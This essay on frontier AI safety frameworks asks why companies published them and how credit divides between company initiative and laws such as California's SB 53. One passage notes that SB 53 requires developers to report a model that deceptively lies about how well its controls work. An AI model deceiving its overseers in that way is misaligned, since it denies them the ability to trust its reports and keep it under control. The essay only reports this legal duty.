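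A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the bill and Anthropic's policy drew on the same advisers. Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and its founder, Paul Christiano, praised the bill in the press release. Anthropic listed the work of ARC Evals, then part of ARC and later METR, among the influences on its policy. In a document dated a week after that policy, METR credited Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" of responsible scaling policies. It also wrote that it had been consulting several parties on the idea, and a footnote to that sentence cites Wiener's press release, a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic's announcement.

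Advisers who work with both a legislator and a company can produce similar documents in the same week without either document causing the other. Close similarities in wording between Anthropic's policy and SB 294 may therefore show only that Christiano and his colleagues were persuasive.

British officials had adopted the idea too. On the day Anthropic published its policy, the government told Parliament that the summit would take place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Donelan asked leading companies in September to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, as the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records. The government issued guidance the same day, suggesting that companies decide in advance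 which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and at what level of danger to slow down or pause.

No forthcoming British law backed Donelan's request, and the guidance was explicitly not mandatory policy. After that autumn's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, a committee asked her whether to expect an AI bill. She said no, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The companies that responded to her request were therefore not preparing for a British law, though they may have cared what other governments at the summit would do next.

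A minister later claimed in the Commons that the government had "secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). That is fair for the October documents but not for frameworks with thresholds. By August 2024, only three of the six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published what METR considered detailed policies. Donelan's request got descriptions of existing practice within weeks, but it did not get Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to write frameworks, which they published only in early 2025.

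In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British exercise, Anthropic came closest to saying that a government had prompted its policy. The company welcomed the government's support for the idea, agreed that such a protocol was key to managing risk, and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt one. It then wrote, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the government's support, to Anthropic's own view of the risks, or to its wish that others would follow, which correspond to three of the four reasons. The submission was also written for the government, which gave Anthropic some reason to be generous about the government's influence.

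### What the idea's designers wanted

The people who designed scaling policies wrote openly about regulation, but none presented the policies as preparation for a particular bill. METR called the policies a first step that safety-concerned labs could take themselves, and said the designers had not written them for policymakers or intended them as a substitute for regulation.

METR expected the frameworks to help future regulators. It thought companies would adopt rough policies, outsiders would compare and criticise them, and staff would learn which tests and precautions worked. Regulators could then borrow the tested practices and hire the people who had used them. METR added that regulators should not simply copy the companies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

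The design also allowed for the possibility that governments might have to step in. METR suggested a clause for cases where a careful company slows down and reckless ones do not. The careful company could continue, but only after trying everything else, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

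Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, gave the fullest account of how voluntary policies could lead to law. He argued that some companies would never adopt such policies, that oversight would be weak, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would offer. But he thought published policies would show policymakers what was already feasible, give critics something specific to attack, and make it more respectable to say that a developer might need to pause.

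He also addressed the suspicion that voluntary policies were a way to avoid regulation. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made regulation harder. In the discussions he had seen, the likely alternative to a voluntary policy was less action, not a stronger law. This is useful evidence about his own motives and the meetings he attended, but it is not much evidence of why company executives took up his idea.

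Others close to Anthropic also treated the policies as a political project. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, called them a "very concrete policy proposal" that could succeed or fail depending on public support. When Anthropic announced its policy, it said it hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals compete to have better safeguards. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, the post that accompanied its chief executive's speech at Bletchley, the company said it wanted countries as well as companies to build on each other's ideas. It later described good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable", which suggests that it wanted others to copy its policy.

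Anthropic also had customers to think about. In a passage of the launch announcement written "from a business perspective", it promised that the policy would not disrupt its products. It compared its tests with those that car and aircraft makers run before a sale, which ultimately benefit customers. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* reproduces the announcement.

A commenter on Christiano's post criticized the same plan, arguing that scaling policies support regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant for it. In the commenter's view, Anthropic had invented its own form of risk management, ignored more established methods, and would now lobby governments to enforce its version, which would reassure the public without making it safer.

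The later record partly supports this criticism. SB 53 requires a document much like Anthropic's and leaves the content to the company, as Anthropic had asked in its 2024 letters about SB 1047. But Anthropic (2025) also asked for stronger rules when it endorsed SB 53, which a company trying to keep the law as weak as possible would be unlikely to do. It said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

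Many of these authors were not neutral. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get scaling policies adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. METR thanked him for help with framing and language. METR's passage on regulation is the clearest statement of the designers' purpose, but it is partly a reply to critics. METR edited it a month after publication because readers had worried that it made the policies sound like a good substitute for law.

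### Why so many frameworks appeared in early 2025

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Seven or eight of the twelve first frameworks came out between January and March 2025, around that deadline.

California legislation is a poor explanation for the cluster. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in September, and SB 53 did not require frameworks when Wiener introduced it in January. That requirement was added in July, after all twelve companies had published theirs.

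Still, the dates do not rule out a delayed effect from SB 1047. A bill signed in September 2024 would ordinarily have taken effect on 1 January 2025, about six weeks before the Paris summit. A company that spent the summer drafting a framework for SB 1047 would have had it nearly finished when Newsom vetoed the bill, and could have released it for the summit.

Which companies wrote frameworks is better evidence. G42, Cohere and Naver are Emirati, Canadian and South Korean, and had much less reason than the large American labs to write a document for California. All three had signed commitments in Seoul, and every other company with a framework on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* made the same commitments, there or later. METR lists six of the twenty signatories as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the others,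 IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

Seven or eight signatories published no framework in 2024 and then released one close to the deadline, which suggests that the commitment prompted them to publish. Careful companies may be more willing both to sign and to publish, but carefulness does not explain this timing. An older version of METR's list shows that xAI published a draft, which makes most sense for a company with a date to meet. xAI released its revised policy in August.

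EU law is a stronger rival explanation than California law. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and officials and experts were working on a code of practice for general-purpose models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the code is voluntary, but that a developer can use it to show compliance with binding duties in the act. Signatories commit to having a safety and security framework before they put a model on the European market. A company with European customers could anticipate this commitment in early 2025.

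However, the final code came out only in July. Mistral, a French company with an obvious reason to prepare for EU rules, is among the signatories without a framework. This also weakens the Seoul explanation, since Mistral broke that promise. Missing the deadline carried no penalty, so a company risked mainly embarrassment.

The frameworks' contents also vary in a way that fits a loosely worded promise. METR checked the twelve for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine, and Magic had seven. The other eight averaged just under seven, with all nine at Meta, Microsoft and G42 but only five at Naver and NVIDIA and four at Cohere. Three of those eight had no capability thresholds, and four had no conditions for halting development. METR checked the versions current in December 2025, which some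 companies may have improved since first publishing them.

None of the nine common elements METR lists is a way to shut down a model already in use. SB 1047 would have required one, and CSIS calls this requirement one of the bill's most controversial provisions. A company drafting mainly for that bill would have had to address it. Some companies may have covered shutdown in passages that METR did not count as common, but the typical framework of early 2025 resembles the older company policies rather than SB 1047.

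The Seoul promise probably also came from company policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the summit, and Google DeepMind released its own the same month, shortly before the companies signed. CSIS thinks the text of the commitments was probably negotiated with the companies in the preceding weeks. If so, a few companies' voluntary documents became the model for a promise to governments, and that promise then led other companies to write similar documents.

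In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a different set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to Zhang and colleagues. They agreed to test models before release and throughout their use, and to manage security vulnerabilities. METR lists no published framework from any Chinese company.

### What happened when the prospect of law changed

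SB 1047's veto is an imperfect test of whether companies wrote their frameworks because they expected a law. Newsom endorsed safety protocols in his veto message and asked experts to help write better rules, so companies still had some reason to expect a law in California.

Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy sixteen days after the veto. The veto probably came too late to influence the text, but the company still went ahead with publication. Soon afterwards it published *The case for targeted regulation*, which described the policy as an example of safeguards that grow with a model's abilities and that a company revises as it learns. A company that had written its policy to prevent a law would have had no reason to argue for regulation just after a governor had blocked a bill. Anthropic's behaviour fits a wish to shape the law, a concern about its own models, or both.

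OpenAI's motives are less clear. It advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Its framework was in place during the last two campaigns and would have helped it argue that California need not intervene. But if that had been the framework's only purpose, OpenAI could have let it lapse after the SB 1047 veto instead of releasing a revised version in April 2025. The company may have wanted a federal law instead of a state one, or its policy staff may have had different aims from the people who wrote the framework.

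In 2025, the Trump administration turned against AI regulation while the EU and California moved towards it. Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all loosened parts of their frameworks between May and September. They may have felt less pressure because federal rules had become unlikely, or they may have trimmed their promises because California was about to make them enforceable. The loosening therefore can't show whether companies expected more law or less.

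METR's count of published frameworks stayed at twelve from March to December 2025, even though in July Wiener added the framework duty to SB 53 and the EU published its code. This is only weak evidence against the readiness explanation, which predicts new adopters as a law approaches. The seven developers most likely to count as large under SB 53 had already published, so there were few potential newcomers. Readiness is much more visible in the compliance documents from Anthropic and xAI, each of which appeared less than two weeks before the act took effect.

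The costly steps that companies took are better evidence of their motives. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The safeguards included tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. No American statute required these measures. These are also the three companies that had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may have contributed, but the companies' promises clearly influenced at least some decisions.

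In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and gave the lack of government action as one reason, which suggests that its motives depended partly on governments. This explanation fits the designers' original plan for voluntary policies to be a first step towards rules for everyone, but it was also convenient for a company that had just weakened a promise. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, disagreed over what Anthropic had meant all along. One recalled that employees, in conversation, had definitely not described the commitments as conditional on other companies adopting similar ones.

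### Why company statements settle little

A company would claim to care about safety whether or not that was its main reason for publishing a framework. As an invented example, suppose that a company motivated by safety would make this claim 95% of the time, and that a company trying to influence a law would make it 85% of the time. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely would raise their estimate that safety was the motive only from 50% to about 53% after hearing the claim. A statement is informative about motive only if companies with other motives would be unlikely to make it.

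Statements about law have the same weakness. Companies that support a bill have a reason to say it codifies their existing practices, because this makes it look reasonable, and companies that oppose it can use the same fact to argue that it is unnecessary. Wiener also had a reason to describe his bills as codification, because this made them easier to pass. They may all have been honest, but they would probably have said much the same whatever led the companies to write their frameworks.

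Companies also tailor their statements to their audience. In 2023 Anthropic told the British government that it supported British ideas, told customers that the policy would not disrupt its products, and told the public about catastrophic risk. All of these statements may have been true, but readers can't tell from them which reason would have been enough on its own for Anthropic to adopt the policy.

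Internal records would be much better evidence, especially if the authors never expected outsiders to read them:

- **The first proposal for the framework.** It would show who asked for it and when. A request from a safety team in early 2023 would point to the company's own motives, while one from lawyers the week after Wiener unveiled SB 294 would point to readiness.
- **Drafts with comments.** A note such as "the bill requires this" beside a clause would show that the company was preparing for a law. A note saying that legislators might copy the clause would show an attempt to influence one.
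- **Project plans from late 2024.** If Microsoft's or Amazon's staff were working towards the February summit, the plans would probably name it as the deadline. They might also show whether the work had begun earlier, for SB 1047.
- **Letters and emails with officials.** Messages from Wiener's office or the British government before 19 September 2023 would show what Anthropic knew about their plans when it was drafting.
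- **Decisions after the veto.** Minutes of a meeting in October 2024 at which executives discussed whether to continue would be the most valuable record, because they would show what the company wanted once the immediate legal pressure had gone.

Even these records would have gaps. Executives may agree on a framework for different reasons, and lawyers often give their frankest advice about an expected law in messages that a company can keep confidential. The people who wrote the first policies could also testify, but they have spent years explaining the policies in public and may remember those explanations better than the original decision.

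California's investigation and lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal some internal documents. But the state's case concerns OpenAI's business practices and the dangers of its models, so the company's reasons for writing a safety framework in 2023 may never come up.

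## Who deserves credit for a rule that firms already followed?

Knowing why companies wrote their safety frameworks would only partly settle how to divide the credit for SB 53. Supporters and sceptics of the law largely agreed that leading developers already did much of what it requires, but they drew different conclusions from that.

### What people claimed

When Senator Scott Wiener added safety frameworks to SB 53 in July 2025, his office wrote in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments". The press release linked to the promises that companies had signed in Seoul. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, made the same claim that day. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, it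 also said the bill would formalise existing practice, and added that the law would now hold every covered model to that standard.

*What is California's AI safety law?*, from the Brookings Institution, concludes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies "already claim to follow" and creates few entirely new duties. But for a company that claims to follow a practice and doesn't, a duty to follow it is new. Brookings also credits the law with replacing self-regulation with duties that carry penalties.

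Trade associations cited companies' existing safety practices as a reason for caution. Robert Boykin of TechNet told an Assembly hearing in July 2025 that many companies were "already investing heavily in robust safety practices", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Wiener later said that opposition from companies such as OpenAI showed the legislation was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). This fits badly with the view that the law codified existing practice, because OpenAI would have had little reason to oppose a law that only wrote down what it was already doing. Wiener also said that it was too soon to judge the law's effect, which was fair because the law had been in force for only a month.

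Others credited politicians and experts. At the signing, Senator Scott Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the working group and helping to refine the bill, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). In a statement published by Wiener's office, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, said Wiener and the working group "deserve great credit". Reed did not mention the companies whose documents the bill drew on.

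### Four separate achievements

These claims conflict less than they seem to because they concern different achievements, all of them necessary: inventing the practice of publishing a safety framework, spreading it to companies that lacked one, keeping companies from dropping it, and making it enforceable.

Companies and their advisers deserve most of the credit for inventing the rule, even though Wiener outlined a similar law in the same month that Anthropic published its policy.

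Government contributed some parts of SB 53 that no company framework contained. CSIS traces the computing threshold in most state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The duty to report a model's dangerous deception also came from legislators. Wiener's office called it a "world-first requirement" and gave the example of a developer whose routine testing catches a model lying about how well its controls are working.

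CSIS doubts that anyone can separate the contributions cleanly, and describes a "coevolution" of governments and companies. The same few companies, academics and campaigners advised on several sets of rules at once. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California working group's report while helping to lead a group drafting the EU's code of practice, and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 before he chaired another of those drafting groups.

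The Seoul commitments did more than SB 53 to spread safety frameworks, since all seven companies likely to count as large developers had one before SB 53 took effect. It did extend the practice of reporting to less open companies, and Tran gives xAI as an example.

SB 53 may also spread the practice to companies it does not cover. Brookings expects investors and large customers to start routinely asking for risk assessments, which would give startups a reason to write them early. It also reports a concern that developers might avoid coverage by training models just below the threshold or arranging their business to stay under the revenue limit.

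Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was that it would keep developers from cutting their safety programmes under competitive pressure. The law stops a large developer from withdrawing its framework but not from weakening it, and it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

That protection also lasts only as long as the law does. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. But President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS also describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would impose similar federal framework duties, so if Congress passed it, companies would probably keep their frameworks, but no longer because of California's law.

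No company can make a rule enforceable against itself, however sincere it is. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, praises mandated transparency for holding developers to their safety commitments.

It is unclear how many companies California now holds to their own safety frameworks. Brookings puts the number at five to eight. CSIS counts only models that Epoch AI placed above the threshold in May 2026, which gives three models from two developers, xAI and OpenAI. The CSIS count is probably too low, because Anthropic has written a compliance framework for the act, and a company outside the act's scope would have little reason to do so.

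### Dividing the credit among eight invented developers

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about who deserves credit. Suppose a state has eight AI developers, and either their own initiative or a state law could lead them to publish safety frameworks.

Without company initiative or a law, none of the eight developers would publish a safety framework. With initiative alone, six would. With a law alone, five would, because legislators with no working frameworks to copy would write a cautious law that covers only the five largest developers. With both, legislators could point to frameworks that already work and require all eight to publish.

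One way to assign credit is to count the developers that would not have published without each cause. Without the law, six of the eight would still have published, so the law gets credit for two. Without the companies' own initiative, five would have, so initiative gets credit for three. This leaves three developers uncredited, because either cause alone would have led them to publish. Crediting each cause with every developer that would have published because of it alone gives five to the law and six to initiative, a total of eleven, because it counts those three developers twice.

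The Shapley value avoids both problems. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to share the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. It takes every order in which the causes could arrive, works out how much each cause adds when it arrives, and averages the results.

If initiative comes first, it adds six developers and the law then adds two. If the law comes first, it adds five and initiative then adds three. Averaged over the two orders, initiative gets credit for 4.5 of the eight developers and the law for 3.5. This gives each cause full credit for the developers that only it could reach and splits credit equally for the three that either could have reached.

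We can also count the developers that the state can hold to their frameworks, instead of those that publish one. Initiative alone binds none, a law alone binds five, and both together bind all eight. If initiative comes first, it adds nothing and the law adds eight. If the law comes first, it adds five, and initiative adds three by making a broader law possible. Averaged over the two orders, initiative gets credit for 1.5 developers and the law for 6.5.

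Both results assume that the state would have passed a law without any company frameworks. It might not have been able to, perhaps because legislators would not have known what to require or because the governor would have vetoed the bill. In that case, there would have been no law to reach anyone without the frameworks, and the shares of credit change again.

| What is counted | Neither cause | Initiative alone | Law alone | Both | Credit to firms | Credit to law |
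|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that publish | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Developers legally bound | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Developers that publish, if no law could pass without frameworks | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Developers legally bound, if no law could pass without frameworks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In all four rows, eight developers publish and the state can hold all eight to what they publish, yet the law's credit ranges from 1 to 6.5. The credit depends on which outcome one counts and on a guess about how many developers a law would have reached without company frameworks, which nobody can observe. Each developer that a law alone would have reached moves half a developer's worth of credit from firms to the law.

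The method can be applied roughly to SB 53. All seven of the likely large developers had published frameworks without the law, and all seven have frameworks with it. If one takes the companies' initiative at face value, the law's share of the credit for publication is half the number of developers that a law alone would have led to publish, so it is between 0 and 3.5 out of seven, or at most half. Its share of the credit for making the frameworks legally binding is between 3.5 and seven, or at least half.

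The companies published first, so a critic could object to averaging in an order that never happened. Counting only the real order credits the law with just the developers it added last, two in the invented example, which is more or less the "adds little" view. But coming first is different from being necessary, and some of the early companies might have published under a law anyway. Being first does earn them credit for inventing the practice, which the count of developers does not measure.

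A harder objection to answer is that the Shapley value gives credit to a backup, a cause that would have produced the result if another had not already done so. If a law would have made all seven real developers publish, the method credits it with 3.5 of them, even though all seven had already published. That may be too much credit for a legislature, since the law did not change how many of them published.

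### Would California have passed a law without the frameworks?

CSIS offers the broadest evidence that the laws depended on company practice. It compared six state bills and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. New York legislators dropped their bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, and none of the later bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

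But this pattern may arise either because legislators trust a duty that companies have shown to be feasible or because they prefer mild bills. Jacqui Irwin, an Assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, told the July 2025 hearing that she had worried about driving innovation out of California. She supported SB 53 that day on the condition that Wiener keep working with its opponents. She was concerned about how burdensome the bill would be and did not mention whether companies had already tried its requirements.

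SB 53's requirement that developers publish a safety framework and follow it is mild mainly because the companies already have frameworks. The same requirement would have meant much more work in 2022, when a developer would have had to decide from scratch what to test for and how to respond to a bad result.

Supporters also used the frameworks as evidence of danger. Steve Newman, who co-founded the company behind Google Docs, told the same hearing that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework warned of systems that would soon be able to create meaningful risks of severe harm. Without such documents, he would have had to rely on outsiders' predictions.

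However, the legislature was willing to go beyond industry practice, passing SB 1047 with audits and a shutdown requirement that no company had adopted. This is only partial evidence that legislators would have acted without the company frameworks, because several were already public.

Other governments have legislated with little help from company frameworks. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, when only a few developers had published frameworks. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and protect them from theft. Its wording is broad, and the EU left the details to a later code of practice. Brookings notes that China requires companies to register their algorithms and to undergo security assessments for some generative AI, though its political system makes it a poor comparison for California.

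It seems likely, then, that a law could have passed without the frameworks. It would probably have been vaguer, like the EU's, or more prescriptive, like SB 1047, and therefore easier to veto. Either would have been less likely to produce the detailed documents that companies now publish. Someone who considers the two assumptions in the table equally likely would credit the law with 2.25 of the eight developers on publication and 5.25 on legal force. The example is invented, so the exact figures mean little, but it shows that credit can be estimated even when the counterfactual is uncertain.

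### If companies were already expecting a law

The number of companies that would have published safety frameworks without the prospect of a law is also uncertain. Some of their initiative may have been a response to legislation they expected. If so, counting it as a separate cause gives companies credit for something legislators prompted.

In the invented example, suppose that two of the six volunteers published only because they thought a law was coming. If nobody had expected a law, initiative alone would have produced four frameworks instead of six. The companies' credit for publication then falls from 4.5 to 3.5 and the law's rises to 4.5, giving the law the larger share. The same arithmetic applies if the two companies were sincere but would have dropped their frameworks a few years later under pressure from competitors. So if Anthropic's worry about competition was right, the law has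 a stronger claim to credit.

The evidence supports only a modest correction of this kind, because the companies' promise to governments explains the largest group of frameworks better than fear of a law does.

Treating that promise as a third cause exposes a weakness in the method. Suppose that three of the six volunteers were pioneers who would have published on their own, and that the other three published because of a promise to governments. The promise was modelled on the pioneers' documents, so it achieves nothing without them. A law alone reaches five developers, and a law combined with the pioneers' example reaches all eight. Averaging over the six possible orders gives the pioneers 3.5, the promise 0.5 and the law 4. Nothing about the law has changed, but its share has risen from 3.5 to 4 because the companies' side is now counted as two causes instead of one.

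Companies may deserve blame as well as credit. Critics of the frameworks suspect that developers wrote them partly to head off stricter rules. If that worked, the companies' initiative made some outcomes worse. Suppose a law written without company frameworks would have required audits of five developers, while the law that copied the frameworks requires none. For audits, the companies' Shapley value is −2.5 and the law's is +2.5, which add up to the zero audits that took place. Nothing in the record shows that the frameworks caused California to drop its audits. But anyone who credits companies with making a law acceptable should also consider what the law lost in the process.

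### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows SB 53's influence. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The text Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December had no such ban. CSIS reports that New York also removed whistleblower protections and adopted California's tests for which developers the law covers, based on computing power and revenue.

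CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards California's law once it had passed in a form the industry could accept. If so, California deserves credit for giving a second large state a workable model, but it also bears some responsibility for the loss of a ban that would have gone well beyond SB 53.

Incident reporting is the main duty in New York's law that developers had not already adopted. Companies must report within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, while California normally allows 15 days. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough to be covered. CSIS, which is probably right, reports that this kind of requirement met fierce opposition and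 that the signed text leaves it out. At the July 2025 hearing, a California Chamber of Commerce representative said the version New York's legislature passed had no audit requirement either, and used this to argue against adding one to SB 53.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks, which California and New York had declined to require. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, developers must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act's ban on false statements begins in 2027.

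Audits of this kind go beyond what even the most willing developers did. Anthropic came closest by promising a yearly review, but it could have withdrawn that promise. SB 315 makes an audit mandatory, although the company will presumably still choose among qualified auditors. The idea came from legislators. California wrote the duty into two bills but never enacted it, and Illinois later adopted it.

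CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. OpenAI had fought both California bills, so its support was a considerable change. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, helped shape the Illinois bill and backed its audits. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

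Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the big international accounting companies could already do the work. Legislators also amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor and what an audit should include, protected confidential business information, and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

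Two features of the law probably made it easier for companies to accept. An auditor checks a developer against the developer's own text, so a company has little to fear if it keeps its promises, especially if it made few. Matching state laws are also more convenient than conflicting ones. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April 2026 that federal rules would be better, but that Illinois, California and New York could lead with "aligned frameworks" and create a national direction. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population and 40% of its AI market, WTOP News reports.

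Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, acknowledged the audits' main limit, which is that a company could promise four precautions, take all four, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. He wants outside experts to assess the risks directly and judge whether a model is ready for release.

CSIS raises a different problem with SB 315, which puts duties on auditors as well as developers. Auditors who break the rules could face penalties, and that might discourage small independent research groups, which now do much of the outside testing of AI models. That might leave the market to large accounting firms with more lawyers and less experience of AI.

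Illinois may also strengthen California's law. If a developer uses the same framework in both states, Illinois will require it to publish a summary of an audit of the framework that California's Attorney General enforces. If the summary showed that the developer had skipped a promised test, California would have a kind of evidence that its own law does not produce, and Illinois could deserve some of the credit for enforcing SB 53.

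### Auditors without a duty to hire them

Newsom signed two more AI laws in September 2026, both about auditing AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The law firm Wiley adds in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* that the state's Government Operations Agency will write the rules for choosing and regulating the "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

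Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that had briefly added audits to SB 53. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", she said of the new laws. CBS News quotes her, McNerney and Newsom supporting the laws, but quotes no companies. Newsom also called for national regulation.

Newsom's office described these as the country's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. But CSIS had reported by June that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted laws on independent verification organisations, so the claim to be first needs qualifying. Wiener had predicted in February that audit provisions might return under California's next governor. Part of what he wanted instead returned under Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047.

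Neither law codifies an industry practice, because AI companies never had a common system for accrediting auditors. The laws address the shortage of qualified auditors that worried legislators in 2025. But as CBS News and Wiley describe them, they regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to use one. Until the Illinois requirement begins in 2028, a large developer can comply with SB 53 without hiring anyone on California's new registry.
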